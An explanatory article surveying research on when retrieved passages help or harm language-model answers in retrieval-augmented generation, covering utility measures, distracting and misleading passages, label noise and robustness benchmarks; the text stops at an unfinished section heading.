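# Can a language model tell helpful retrieved context from harmful context?

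## How retrieved text enters an answer and how it can mislead

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches text from a store of documents, and a language model answers a question with that text in its prompt, the input it reads before writing. This gives the model access to facts that its training missed or that have changed since. RAG improves answers a good deal on average, but for some questions the fetched text turns a right answer into a wrong one.

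In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, about 14,000 short factual questions, first without retrieved text and then with one paragraph from Wikipedia. One question was "Who was the director of Black?" Without the paragraph, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali. The retrieved paragraph was a biography of Noel Black, an American film and television director whose surname matches the film's title, and with it GPT-3 answered "Noel Black".

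Retrieved text corrected GPT-3's answer to another question, "Who was the director of The White Suit?" On its own, GPT-3 wrongly named Sachin Kundalkar. The search program then found a paragraph about Lazar Ristovski, who directed the film, and GPT-3 gave Ristovski's name.

An answer without fetched text is a closed-book answer, and an answer with it is an open-book answer. Sorting all the questions by whether each answer was right gives four groups:

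| | Open-book right | Open-book wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book right | 24% | 10% |
| Closed-book wrong | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41%, because it corrected the answers to 17% of the questions and turned right answers into wrong ones on another 10%. If the system had always kept the better of its answers with and without retrieval, it would have scored 51%. To do that, it would need to tell the Noel Black paragraph from the Ristovski paragraph without being given the right answer.

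### From document store to answer

A RAG system produces an open-book answer in five steps. Most of the settings below come from *IRB* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems by Do, Taleka and colleagues.

1. The builders fill the store. They collect documents and cut them into chunks. Do and colleagues collected web pages that Wikipedia articles cite, and cut them into chunks of 512 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.
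2. The retriever, which is the search program, scores the chunks against the question. Some retrievers match words. The standard formula, BM25, gives a chunk credit for each question word it contains, and more credit for rarer words. Others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system keeps the *k* best-scoring texts, the "top *k*". Do and colleagues kept five documents, and Mallen and colleagues one paragraph. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads each candidate together with the question and reorders the list.
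4. The system builds the prompt from the retrieved texts, the question and an instruction. In *IRB* the prompt also gave each page's source and date, and encouraged the model to write "I don't know" where that was the honest answer.
5. The model generates the answer one token at a time.

Word matching and embeddings fail on different questions. In *IRB*, BM25, which matches words, scored 75.6 out of 100 for ranking when the supporting pages were in English, but 13.4 when they were in another language and few words could match. An OpenAI embedding model scored 69.4 and 50.2 in the same two cases.

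The fifth step has a simple formula. Let *q* be the question, *D* the retrieved text and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ the tokens of an answer. In notation adapted from Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, the model gives that answer with probability

$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})$$

closed-book, and

$$p(y \mid q, D) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid D, q, y_{<i})$$

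open-book, where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. The same network with the same parameters computes both. *D* bears on every token of the answer, and nothing in the formula marks it as reliable or unreliable. If a model discounts a bad passage, it does so only through what it learned in training or through an instruction in the prompt.

When the retriever works well, accuracy improves greatly. On the *IRB* questions with English sources, GPT-5 answered 41.9% correctly closed-book and 84.9% open-book. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini improved from 11.4% to 82.8%.

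### Why a close match can mislead

The retriever scores a text by how closely it resembles the question, which is a poor guide to how the text will affect the answer. *SlimRAG* (2025) gives a small example. For the question "What is the gender of this waiter?", the two closest terms in the embeddings were "waiter" and "waitress". "Waitress" points to the wrong answer, while "male", which would help, was farther away. Names cause the same problem in full-sized systems. Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, could say who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, but it answered incorrectly when Yoran and colleagues gave it a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper.

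The distinction between topical relevance (the text is about the subject of the query) and utility (the text is useful to the person asking) comes from information science. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Cooper's work in 1971. In RAG, utility is how much a text improves the model's answer. *LURE-RAG* (2026) reports that early RAG systems relied on relevance and did not optimise for utility. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) found that relevance and utility can differ even when the model, the prompt and the candidate passages stay the same. Utility also depends on the model, and *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that the passages useful to one model do not carry over to another.

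Text on the right subject can mislead too. *GT-FENG* (2026) tested eleven models on questions about amounts in legal articles that exist in several versions. The retriever supplied the current versions, but the right answer depended on the version that applied to the case. Of the wrong answers, 59.9% were amounts that appear in the current version but not in the applicable one.

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. Answering "Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?" requires two facts and a comparison. On a set of such questions, Llama-2-13B scored 65.6% without retrieved text. When Yoran and colleagues added Google's top result, the score fell to between 59.6% and 63.8%, depending on the prompt.

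A better retriever finds the right passage more often, but the wrong passages it returns are also more likely to mislead the model. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that lacked the answer, told them to decline if the answer was missing, and measured how likely they were to answer anyway. Passages that the retriever ranked higher were more distracting on average, and adding a reranker made the top passages more distracting still. The researchers' explanation is that a passage close enough to the question to be retrieved is also close enough to mislead the model. Even when the prompt included the right passage, adding one strongly distracting passage lowered seven models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) also describes distracting passages overriding correct ones, even after reranking.

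The model often copies the wrong answer from the passage. In one of their datasets, Yoran and colleagues examined answers that low-ranked passages had made wrong, and found the wrong name in the passage 77% of the time. With random passages the figure was 37%, so irrelevant text can also make an answer wrong without containing the wrong name.

Checking whether the passage contains the right answer would catch many of these cases, but a working system has no answer key. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions GPT-3 got right only after reading it, and for 14% of those it got wrong only after reading it. Even an answer key would leave odd cases. When asked what country Pierre is in, GPT-3 first said France, then changed its answer to the United States after reading a paragraph about an American basketball player named Pierre. The second answer was correct because the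 question meant the city in South Dakota.

### Passages and worked examples

Most experiments retrieve passages of text like the ones above, but others retrieve labelled examples, which are inputs of the same kind as the new one with their answers attached. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Biomedical NLP* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses labelled examples. In one of its tasks, the model labels a sentence True if it reports a drug's side effect and False if it doesn't. For each new sentence, the retriever finds a similar one in the task's training set. The prompt shows that sentence with its label (for example, a report of a shrinking hemangioma, labelled False) and then gives the new sentence.

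Retrieved passages and worked examples mislead in different ways. A passage may contain a false statement, or a true one about the wrong Jason, and the model can copy either. A worked example shows how to label a new input by analogy, without stating anything about that input, and it misleads when its own label is wrong. Li and colleagues used wrong labels on purpose. To spot a bad passage, a model has to judge whether it is about the right subject and whether it is true, while spotting a wrong label requires solving the example and comparing the answers. A good score on one kind of material is therefore weak evidence about the other.

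### Terms that the experiments share

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can recall from its training without retrieved text. GPT-3 used it to give its closed-book answer about *Black*. Recall is incomplete even for text in the training data. In *NanoKnow* (2026), showing small models a passage from their own training data roughly doubled their accuracy on one set of questions.

A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the retrieved text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) creates conflicts by editing one statement in a passage. In one case, the right answer is "Tomb Raider", but the edited passage supports "Uncharted".

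Their results show that recent models still lose right answers this way. On trivia questions that each model had answered correctly closed-book, GPT-5.6 switched to the planted answer 8% to 9% of the time, depending on the answer's position in the passage, and Claude Opus 4.6 switched 3% to 8% of the time. The prompt in those tests let the models rely on their own knowledge. When the prompt told them to put the documents first even if they seemed mistaken, the rates rose to about 20% for GPT-5.6 and 13% to 19% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports a much higher figure for the older GPT-4o, which lost 57% of its right answers when the retrieved context was entirely wrong. That test included only 74 such answers and used different passages and prompts, so the gap does not measure progress.

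*Hidden states* are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect some property. For example, they might record the hidden states for a thousand questions with known outcomes, train a probe to separate the questions where retrieved text spoiled the answer from those where it rescued the answer, and test the probe on new questions. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, though the model may not use it when it answers.

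*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions, each paired with a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage, to teach it to use good passages and ignore the rest.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. A passage like the one about Noel Black worsens calibration if it makes the model sure of a wrong name.

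In *IRB*, Llama-3.3-70B abstained (declined to answer) on 10% of questions when the retriever had found all the supporting pages and on 52% when it had not. Do and colleagues interpret such increases as a sign that models often detect irrelevant context. But detection was far from complete, since six of their eight models also gave more wrong answers when retrieval failed.

*Balanced accuracy* is a way of scoring verdicts when one class is much larger than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 passages are helpful and 10 are harmful. A model that calls every passage helpful is right 90% of the time but catches no harmful passages. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on the two classes, here 100% and 0%, so the model scores 50%.

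### What a system could do with the verdict

A system that recognises harmful context, an ability Li and colleagues call negative awareness, can ignore the passage and keep its closed-book answer, which would have preserved the answer "Bhansali". It can also search again, with other words or in another store. It can repair the context by cutting the passage down to the relevant parts or adding text from a second source. If neither memory nor context seems reliable, it can abstain.

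Some systems already choose among such remedies. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt one of them. A separate small model scores each retrieved document against the question. If at least one document scores high, the system trims the documents to their relevant parts. If all score low, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the trimmed documents with web results.

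Each of these remedies does harm when the judgment of the retrieved text is wrong. If GPT-3 had ignored all its retrieved paragraphs, it would have kept the 10% of answers that retrieval made wrong but lost the 17% that retrieval corrected, leaving it with fewer correct answers than if it had used them all.

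## What makes context helpful or harmful to a particular model

Before anyone can test whether a model recognises harmful context, each passage needs a label for what it did to the answer. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* defines the utility of a passage as

$$u(d; L, q) = \mathrm{Acc}(L(q, d)) - \mathrm{Acc}(L(q, \varnothing))$$

Here *d* is the passage, *L* is the language model and *q* is the question. *L*(*q*, *d*) is the model's answer with the passage (open-book), and *L*(*q*, ∅) is its answer without it (closed-book). Acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

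With this scoring, *u* is +1 when the passage turns a wrong answer into a right one (helpful context), −1 when it turns a right answer into a wrong one (harmful context), and 0 when it doesn't change whether the answer is right. The paper has a name only for passages with positive utility, so using "harmful" for −1 extends its definition.

As an invented example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, first without retrieval and then with one passage each:

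| | Open-book right | Open-book wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book right | 50 (*u* = 0) | 8 spoiled (*u* = −1) |
| Closed-book wrong | 20 rescued (*u* = +1) | 22 (*u* = 0) |

The model scores 50 + 8 = 58 closed-book and 50 + 20 = 70 open-book. The gain of 12 is the sum of the utilities, 20 − 8. If the system detected all eight harmful passages and kept its closed-book answers for those questions, it would score 78. Neither answer is right for the other 22 questions, so the system would need to search again or abstain.

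If an imperfect detector rejects a share *h* of the harmful passages and a share *f* of the helpful ones, the score becomes 70 + 8*h* − 20*f*. The detector improves on plain retrieval only if *h* is more than 2.5 times *f*. For example, a detector that rejects six of the eight harmful passages and six of the 20 helpful ones leaves the score at 70. Accepting or rejecting the remaining 72 passages doesn't affect accuracy.

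### Why the label depends on the model and the prompt

A passage can help a model only on questions it would otherwise answer wrongly, and harm it only on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. The same passage can therefore help one model and harm another. A model that knows more has less to gain from retrieval and more to lose. This fits a result in *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Adding retrieved text lowered the score on a health benchmark by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The paper doesn't settle whether the models used good passages badly or the passages had little to offer, but it suggests the first is more likely.

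For context to help, a model must also be able to use it. On two datasets, only about half of the passages that human annotators chose as evidence had positive utility for a given model. The passages with positive utility tended to have lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable to the model.

The prompt also affects whether context helps or harms a model. *In RAG We Trust* (2026) describes a model that was right 83.7% of the time closed-book. Given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs. It also lost some answers with ordinary retrieval. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, it said the San Francisco 49ers closed-book and "Not enough information" open-book. Acc counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so the utility is −1, even though the passages had not misled the model. If the prompt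 had let the model use its own knowledge, the same passages might have had a utility of 0.

### Harm, irrelevance, falsehood and insufficiency

Whether a passage harms a model depends on what the model would have answered without it. People often describe bad passages as irrelevant, false or incomplete, but these properties differ from harm because they don't depend on that answer.

| Property | What one has to compare |
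|---|---|
| Harm | The model's answers with and without the passage |
| Irrelevance | The subject of the passage and the subject of the question |
| Falsehood | The statements in the passage and the facts |
| Insufficiency | The information in the passage and the information the question calls for |

An irrelevant passage does no harm if it doesn't affect the model's answer, and a false passage does no harm if the model would have been wrong without it. But a true passage on the right subject can still turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

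### True passages that mislead

In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse is true and closely related, but it supplies the wrong colour. The researchers tested such passages on 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Llama-2-7B scored 56.4% when its prompt held only the document with the answer. Adding one related document without the answer lowered the score to between 43% and 46%, depending on the order of the two documents.

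*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares true and false passages that point to the same wrong answer. One question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The true but misleading passage gives the wage for January 1, 2016, and names that date. The false passage gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. The dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for "insufficient information". Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they analyzed only the questions it had answered correctly without context.

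The true passage made the models switch to the wrong answer it pointed to in 29.3% of cases, and the false passage did so in 75.4%. Checking only whether passages are true would miss all the harm done by the true ones. The gap between the two rates has more than one cause. Besides being untrue, the false passage is directly about the date in the question, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Some of the models' correct answers without context may also have been lucky guesses, which a passage could easily overturn.

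The test that Amiraz and colleagues use for distracting passages makes no use of the closed-book answer. A passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers instead of writing "NO-RESPONSE", as its instructions require when the passage lacks the answer:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(d) = 1 - p(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, d)$$

The measure runs from 0 to 1 and takes little compute, since the model only has to process the prompt. A high score doesn't always mean that the passage did harm, because the model might have answered wrongly without it, or might ignore the instruction and answer correctly from memory. Because of the second case, the researchers use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question.

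The ranking predicts which passages do more harm. The strongly distracting passages, which all had an effect above 0.8, lowered seven models' scores by 6 to 11 points even beside the right passage. In the same test, passages below 0.2 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only half a point.

A passage that rejects a wrong answer can still lead a model to give that answer. In one example, the question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the right answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage written by a language model for the experiment calls it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B still answered with that film, although the prompt also included a passage with the right answer. The misleading passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Across many passages, however, the distracting effects for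 the seven models were strongly correlated, so passages that distract one model tend to distract the others too.

Related text that lacks the answer seems to lower scores less with longer documents and newer models. In *MUDDLE* (2026), Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues asked models 270 questions about long reports and papers. They placed each source document among either related documents without the answer or unrelated documents. GPT-5 mini scored 3.0 points lower with two related documents than with two unrelated ones, and 4.1 points lower with four. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 showed no consistent difference. The related and unrelated documents were about the same length, so the gap for GPT-5 mini comes mainly from their subject matter.

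### False or random text that improves the score

A worked example with a wrong label can still help a model by showing the required answer format. Suppose a task requires the single word "True" or "False", and a model gives the correct answer, "True", in a paragraph that the grading program can't match. If the model replies with only "True" after the mislabeled example is added, the example has a utility of +1.

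*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) supports the idea that form matters. It sorts seven kinds of retrieval noise into beneficial and harmful groups, and reports that the beneficial kinds help partly by making answers more standardised. The best-studied case, however, involves random documents instead of false examples.

Cuconasu and colleagues found that putting 14 random Wikipedia passages before the document with the answer raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%. They had expected random passages to lower accuracy. With four random passages, the accuracy of MPT, another small open model, rose from 21.5% to 29.3%. But when the random passages were between the answer document and the question, Llama-2-7B did worse than with no random passages. When the researchers added random text to the results of a real retriever, accuracy rose by up to 35% in relative terms, and even strings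 of random words helped. They suggested that the extra text might keep the model's attention from concentrating on too few tokens. Attention was more spread out with random documents, with about three times the entropy, but the researchers did not consider this a definitive explanation.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect and found a simpler explanation for much of it. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, and the software cut off every output after 15. With this setup, Llama-3-8B scored 14.6% when given the answer document alone and 68.7% when 12 random documents were added. The first score was low because nearly three quarters of the outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by a reminder to extract five tokens. For Llama-2, many wrong outputs were refusals that the prompt had invited.

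The researchers then removed the five-token limit and the invitation to refuse, used the chat format the models had been trained on, and allowed 100 tokens of output. Adding 14 random documents to the answer document now lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 87.0% to 85.1% and Llama-2-7B's from 81.3% to 78.9%. Under a second revised prompt, only Qwen2.5 still gained from random text, by about two points. All these tests placed the answer document next to the question, so they don't show whether random text would still help a real retriever under a better prompt.

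Random text clearly hurts performance when it replaces useful passages. When Yoran and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B a random passage instead of a retrieved one, its score fell by more than 10 points on average across five datasets. But in the experiments on helpful noise, the right document was usually still in the prompt, and a utility of +1 might mean only that the random text led the model to finish its answer in a form the grader accepted.

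### Relevant passages that lack the answer

A passage can be on the right subject and still lack the information needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because Paris could be in France or Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

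The definition of sufficient context does not require *A′* to be correct. The false passage about California's minimum wage is both sufficient and harmful, since it gives a plausible figure for the right date. Joren and colleagues deliberately left out a correctness requirement so that a system could judge sufficiency without an answer key. On 115 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency with 93% accuracy.

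The researchers used Gemini's labels to sort the questions in three datasets. In one dataset, whose questions require several facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient. Leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, probably mainly because they already knew many of the answers. In those cases, the passage's utility would be 0. But the models also correctly answered some questions that they had gotten wrong closed-book, so the incomplete passage helped with those.

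One such question is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context identifies the title as a video game and includes the fact that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but not that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. A model can supply that link itself. In other cases, the passage clarified an ambiguous question without answering it, or the question was yes-or-no and the model may have guessed. A system that discarded every insufficient passage would lose these correct answers.

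Insufficient context can also do harm by making a model less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the new answers were right, but when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't capture this change because it counts both abstentions and false answers as wrong, so *u* is 0 when a model abstains without retrieval and answers falsely with it.

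Context can become insufficient after retrieval, when the system cuts documents to fit a length limit. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 7,739 questions for which the top five results included every document needed. For 27% of them, the answer text no longer appeared in the prompt after the cuts. A minority of these prompts still contained the answer in other words. For the rest, labeling the context sufficient based on the full retrieved documents would be wrong, because the prompt no longer contained the answer.

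### Why the labels are uncertain

An experiment can label a passage harmful when something else changed the answer. Yoran and colleagues manually checked 240 questions that Llama-2-13B had answered correctly without retrieval but wrongly with a low-ranked or random passage. The retrieved text caused the error in 73% of them. If that rate held elsewhere, a detector that agreed with every "harmful" label would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

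A passage can look helpful or harmful by chance, because language models usually pick each token partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, with or without a retrieved passage. If the experimenter runs each prompt once, the model has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance of being right without the passage and wrong with it. About 16 passages will therefore look harmful, and another 16 will look helpful. Repeating each run and averaging the results reduces this problem. A passage's utility is then the difference between the rates of correct answers with and without it, which can be anywhere from −1 to +1.

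Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured how much a DeepSeek model's answers to 400 questions varied. Two answers to the same prompt, with the same retrieved text, differed in meaning 10.9% of the time. When the document store grew to seven times as many parts and the retrieved text changed, answers from before and after differed 21.1% of the time. About half of that disagreement would have occurred with no change to the store. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because 46 of 800 comparisons went from matching the reference answer to not matching it, while 34 went the other way.

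Making the model always choose its most probable token removes most of the randomness, but the label can still depend on trivial details of the prompt. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026), Yu, Heyman and colleagues inserted blank space into the background text of medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B's answer changed from wrong to right at 5.2% of the insertion points and from right to wrong at 12.5%. For Qwen2.5-72B both figures were 1.4%, so its accuracy stayed the same even though individual answers changed.

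These changes mostly affected close calls. Yu and colleagues measured how close with the margin

$$m = \log p(o^*) - \max_{o \neq o^*} \log p(o)$$

where *o*\* is the correct option and *o* any other option. A positive margin means that the model answers correctly, and a margin near zero means that a small disturbance can change the answer. The researchers also tested whether inserted text pushed answers in the right direction or merely disturbed them. They kept the size of each change in margin but gave it a random sign, and repeated this 1,000 times. To pass, a method had to correct more answers than these random versions did without also breaking more. Explanations written by a stronger model raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy by 9.3 points but failed the test, because they also broke more answers than chance would predict. A rise in accuracy can therefore leave it unclear whether the added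 text worked through its content.

**Grading by string match.** Many experiments count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. Cuconasu and colleagues point out that this rule rejects "Roosevelt" when the reference is "President Roosevelt". The rule can therefore misgrade the answer given without a passage but not the one given with it. If a model writes "Roosevelt" from memory and then copies "President Roosevelt" from the passage, the passage gets a utility of +1 although the model named the same man both times. Stricter grading, which requires the whole answer to match, also rejects full sentences that contain the right name.

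Exact matching also misses real changes. Ning and Li found 40 questions on which the model gave one answer twice with the small store and a different answer twice with the large one. On 35 of them, none of the four answers matched the reference exactly, so the score did not change. Using another language model as the judge avoids many of these problems but introduces other errors. A DeepSeek judge and an OpenAI judge agreed on whether two answers meant the same thing for 95.7% of a sample of 1,400 pairs. The reference answer can also cause scoring errors. Joren and colleagues found cases in which it conflicted with the source, so a model that followed the source was marked wrong.

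**Combinations of passages.** The formula scores one passage at a time, but most systems put several in the prompt. Suppose the question is where Bob was born. One passage says that Bob's mother is Alice, and another says that all of Alice's children were born in New York. For a model that doesn't know the answer, each passage alone may have a utility of 0, while the two together have a utility of +1. A more general measure asks what *d* adds to a set *D* of passages already in the prompt:

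$$\mathrm{Acc}(L(q, D \cup \{d\})) - \mathrm{Acc}(L(q, D))$$

When *D* is empty, this is the original formula.

Harm also depends on the other passages in the prompt and their order. When Wang and colleagues added a correct passage, the rate at which the true but misleading passage caused a switch to the wrong answer fell from 29.3% to 0.9%. The false passage still caused a switch in 38.1% of cases when it came before the correct passage, but in 3.9% when it came after.

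Testing every combination of passages soon requires a lot of computation. Five passages have 32 possible subsets, or 326 arrangements if order counts, and each needs its own model run. *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instead trains a smaller model to predict each passage's influence from the question and the other passages in the list. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* evaluates passages only one at a time and acknowledges this limitation, which matters most for questions that require several facts.

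## Resisting bad context is not the same as recognising it

A model can keep its correct answer when given a bad passage, either because it recognised the fault or because it answered from memory without using the passage. Robustness means answering correctly despite bad context, whereas awareness means recognising that the context is bad. A model can show awareness in its answer, its written reasoning or its reply to a direct question.

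Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, asked 14 models which animal first orbited the Earth. Without a web search, all 14 named Laika. The researchers then altered the models' search results to name Albert II, and several models gave that answer. A model that reads the altered results can respond in four ways (the wording here is invented):

| | Says the results are wrong | Doesn't say so |
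|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | "The results name Albert II, but it was Laika." | "Laika." |
| Answers wrongly | Reasoning: "I recall that it was Laika." Answer: "Albert II." | "Albert II." |

Models often call the results wrong and then follow them anyway. In another part of the study, models did arithmetic by running code, and the researchers altered the numbers that the code printed. Qwen3-235B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, passed on a plausible altered number in 19.2% of cases. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of those runs and contained the correct value in 64.2%.

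A plain "Laika" is the hardest response to interpret, because the model may have silently rejected the results or made no use of them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes the same problem with false premises in users' questions, where one chatbot answered well despite the false premise but never flagged it. It concludes from four models that detecting a falsehood and recovering the right answer are partly independent abilities. Whether a model detected the falsehood matters if the situation changes. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studies how models respond to users who doubt established science, separates active from accidental robustness and reports that robustness in one scientific domain did not carry over to others.

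If a model resists a passage, that passage isn't harmful context for the model, so the model can recognise only that it is false or misleading. Negative awareness in the strict sense therefore applies only when the model fails to resist the passage.

### RAGSTRESS: robustness under a neutral prompt

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured robustness alone, with a benchmark unrelated to the similarly named *RAG-Stress*. They started from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each of its 14,042 test questions into a short reference article that states the right option. Claude 3 Haiku, a small older model from Anthropic, then wrote corrupted versions of every article, at three levels of severity for each of four kinds of corruption:

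- Factual corruption replaces the right option with a wrong one and keeps the authoritative tone.
- Contradiction leaves the right option in place but adds a statement that a different option is right.
- A numeric typo changes a number in the right answer, for example from 100 to 1000, but keeps the right letter.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences and leaves the answer intact.

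All 182,546 articles went into one store, and a filter limited each search to articles of one kind and severity. The system put the five closest articles in the prompt. Since each filter leaves one article per question, usually only one of the five would concern the question. The neutral prompt did not tell the model to distrust the articles or report inconsistencies. The grading program read only the letter of the chosen option.

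Five models answered the same 700 questions in each of 15 conditions, which makes 52,500 answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three severities where they apply:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean articles | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
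| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Whole store, no filter | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

With clean articles, every model scored nearly 100%, so those scores didn't show the large differences in robustness. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 without retrieval, yet scored 45 points lower under factual corruption. Its accuracy fell from 83.1% without retrieval to 29.9%, so the false articles turned correct answers into wrong ones on at least 53% of the questions. Searching the whole store also obscured the worst cases, because the clean articles retrieved let the models recover much of their accuracy even though about 79% of the results were corrupted.

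The high scores under relevance poisoning are weak evidence that models discard irrelevant text, because the right answer was still in the article. Opus 4.6 may have led partly because Haiku, a model from the same family, wrote the corruptions. But Sonnet 4 is also from that family and did much worse.

These scores don't measure whether a model recognised the error. Opus 4.6 could have chosen the right letter because it spotted the error or because it answered from memory. Because the prompt supplied reference articles and asked for an answer, a model might also notice the error and still give the article's wrong answer, as Qwen3-235B did with the altered numbers.

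One indirect clue is that Opus 4.6 scored 89.2% with contradictory articles, 10.6 points more than from memory. On some questions, it must have taken the right option from the article and ignored the added statement. It may have recognised that statement as false or favoured whichever answer came first.

No model's accuracy under factual corruption varied by more than three points across the severity levels. An "obvious" corruption replaces the right option with a clearly inferior one, so a model that checked plausibility should reject it more often than a subtle one. The small variation therefore also suggests that the models were not weighing plausibility, although no human verified that the "obvious" errors were more obvious.

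### Robustness with ordinary retrieval

False articles written for a test may be harder to resist than what a search of Wikipedia returns. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, used 1,500 questions from three datasets and real Wikipedia passages. They tested 11 models with two retrievers, six prompt sizes from 5 to 100 passages, and three orders (best first, best last and random). Their main metric is the no-degradation rate:

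$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\sum_{o}\mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\right]$$

Here *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) is 1 if the model answers question *q* correctly with *k* passages in order *o*, and *f*(*q*, 0) is its closed-book result. The bracket is 1 when the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the closed-book answer, and *Z* is the number of combinations. Retrieval size robustness is how often an answer with *k* passages is at least as good as the answers with every smaller number of passages. Retrieval order robustness is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of correctness across the orders, averaged over questions and sizes.

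All 11 models scored above 80% on all three metrics, and GPT-4o and o3-mini passed 90%. These figures overstate how well the models resist bad context, because a question that a model gets wrong without retrieval counts as a success regardless of its answer with retrieval. GPT-3, for example, would have a no-degradation rate of 90% on the 14,000 short questions, even though retrieval turned 29% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

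The same effect helps explain why Llama-3.1-8B scored as more robust than the 70B version, which had more right answers to lose. Mistral Large, another strong model, failed to preserve its closed-book performance on about 14% of the samples. Keeping the better of its two answers would have raised its accuracy by about 12 points.

Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to raise robustness. One showed the model its own closed-book answer as a draft before it read the passages. This consistently raised robustness without requiring the model to judge the passages, but it seemed to limit the best accuracy that models could reach with retrieval. The other prompt asked the model to pick out the useful passages and answer from those alone, but it did not raise robustness. The researchers suspect that real retrieved passages are harder to sort than the artificial noise in earlier tests.

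### RGB: separate scores for detection and correction

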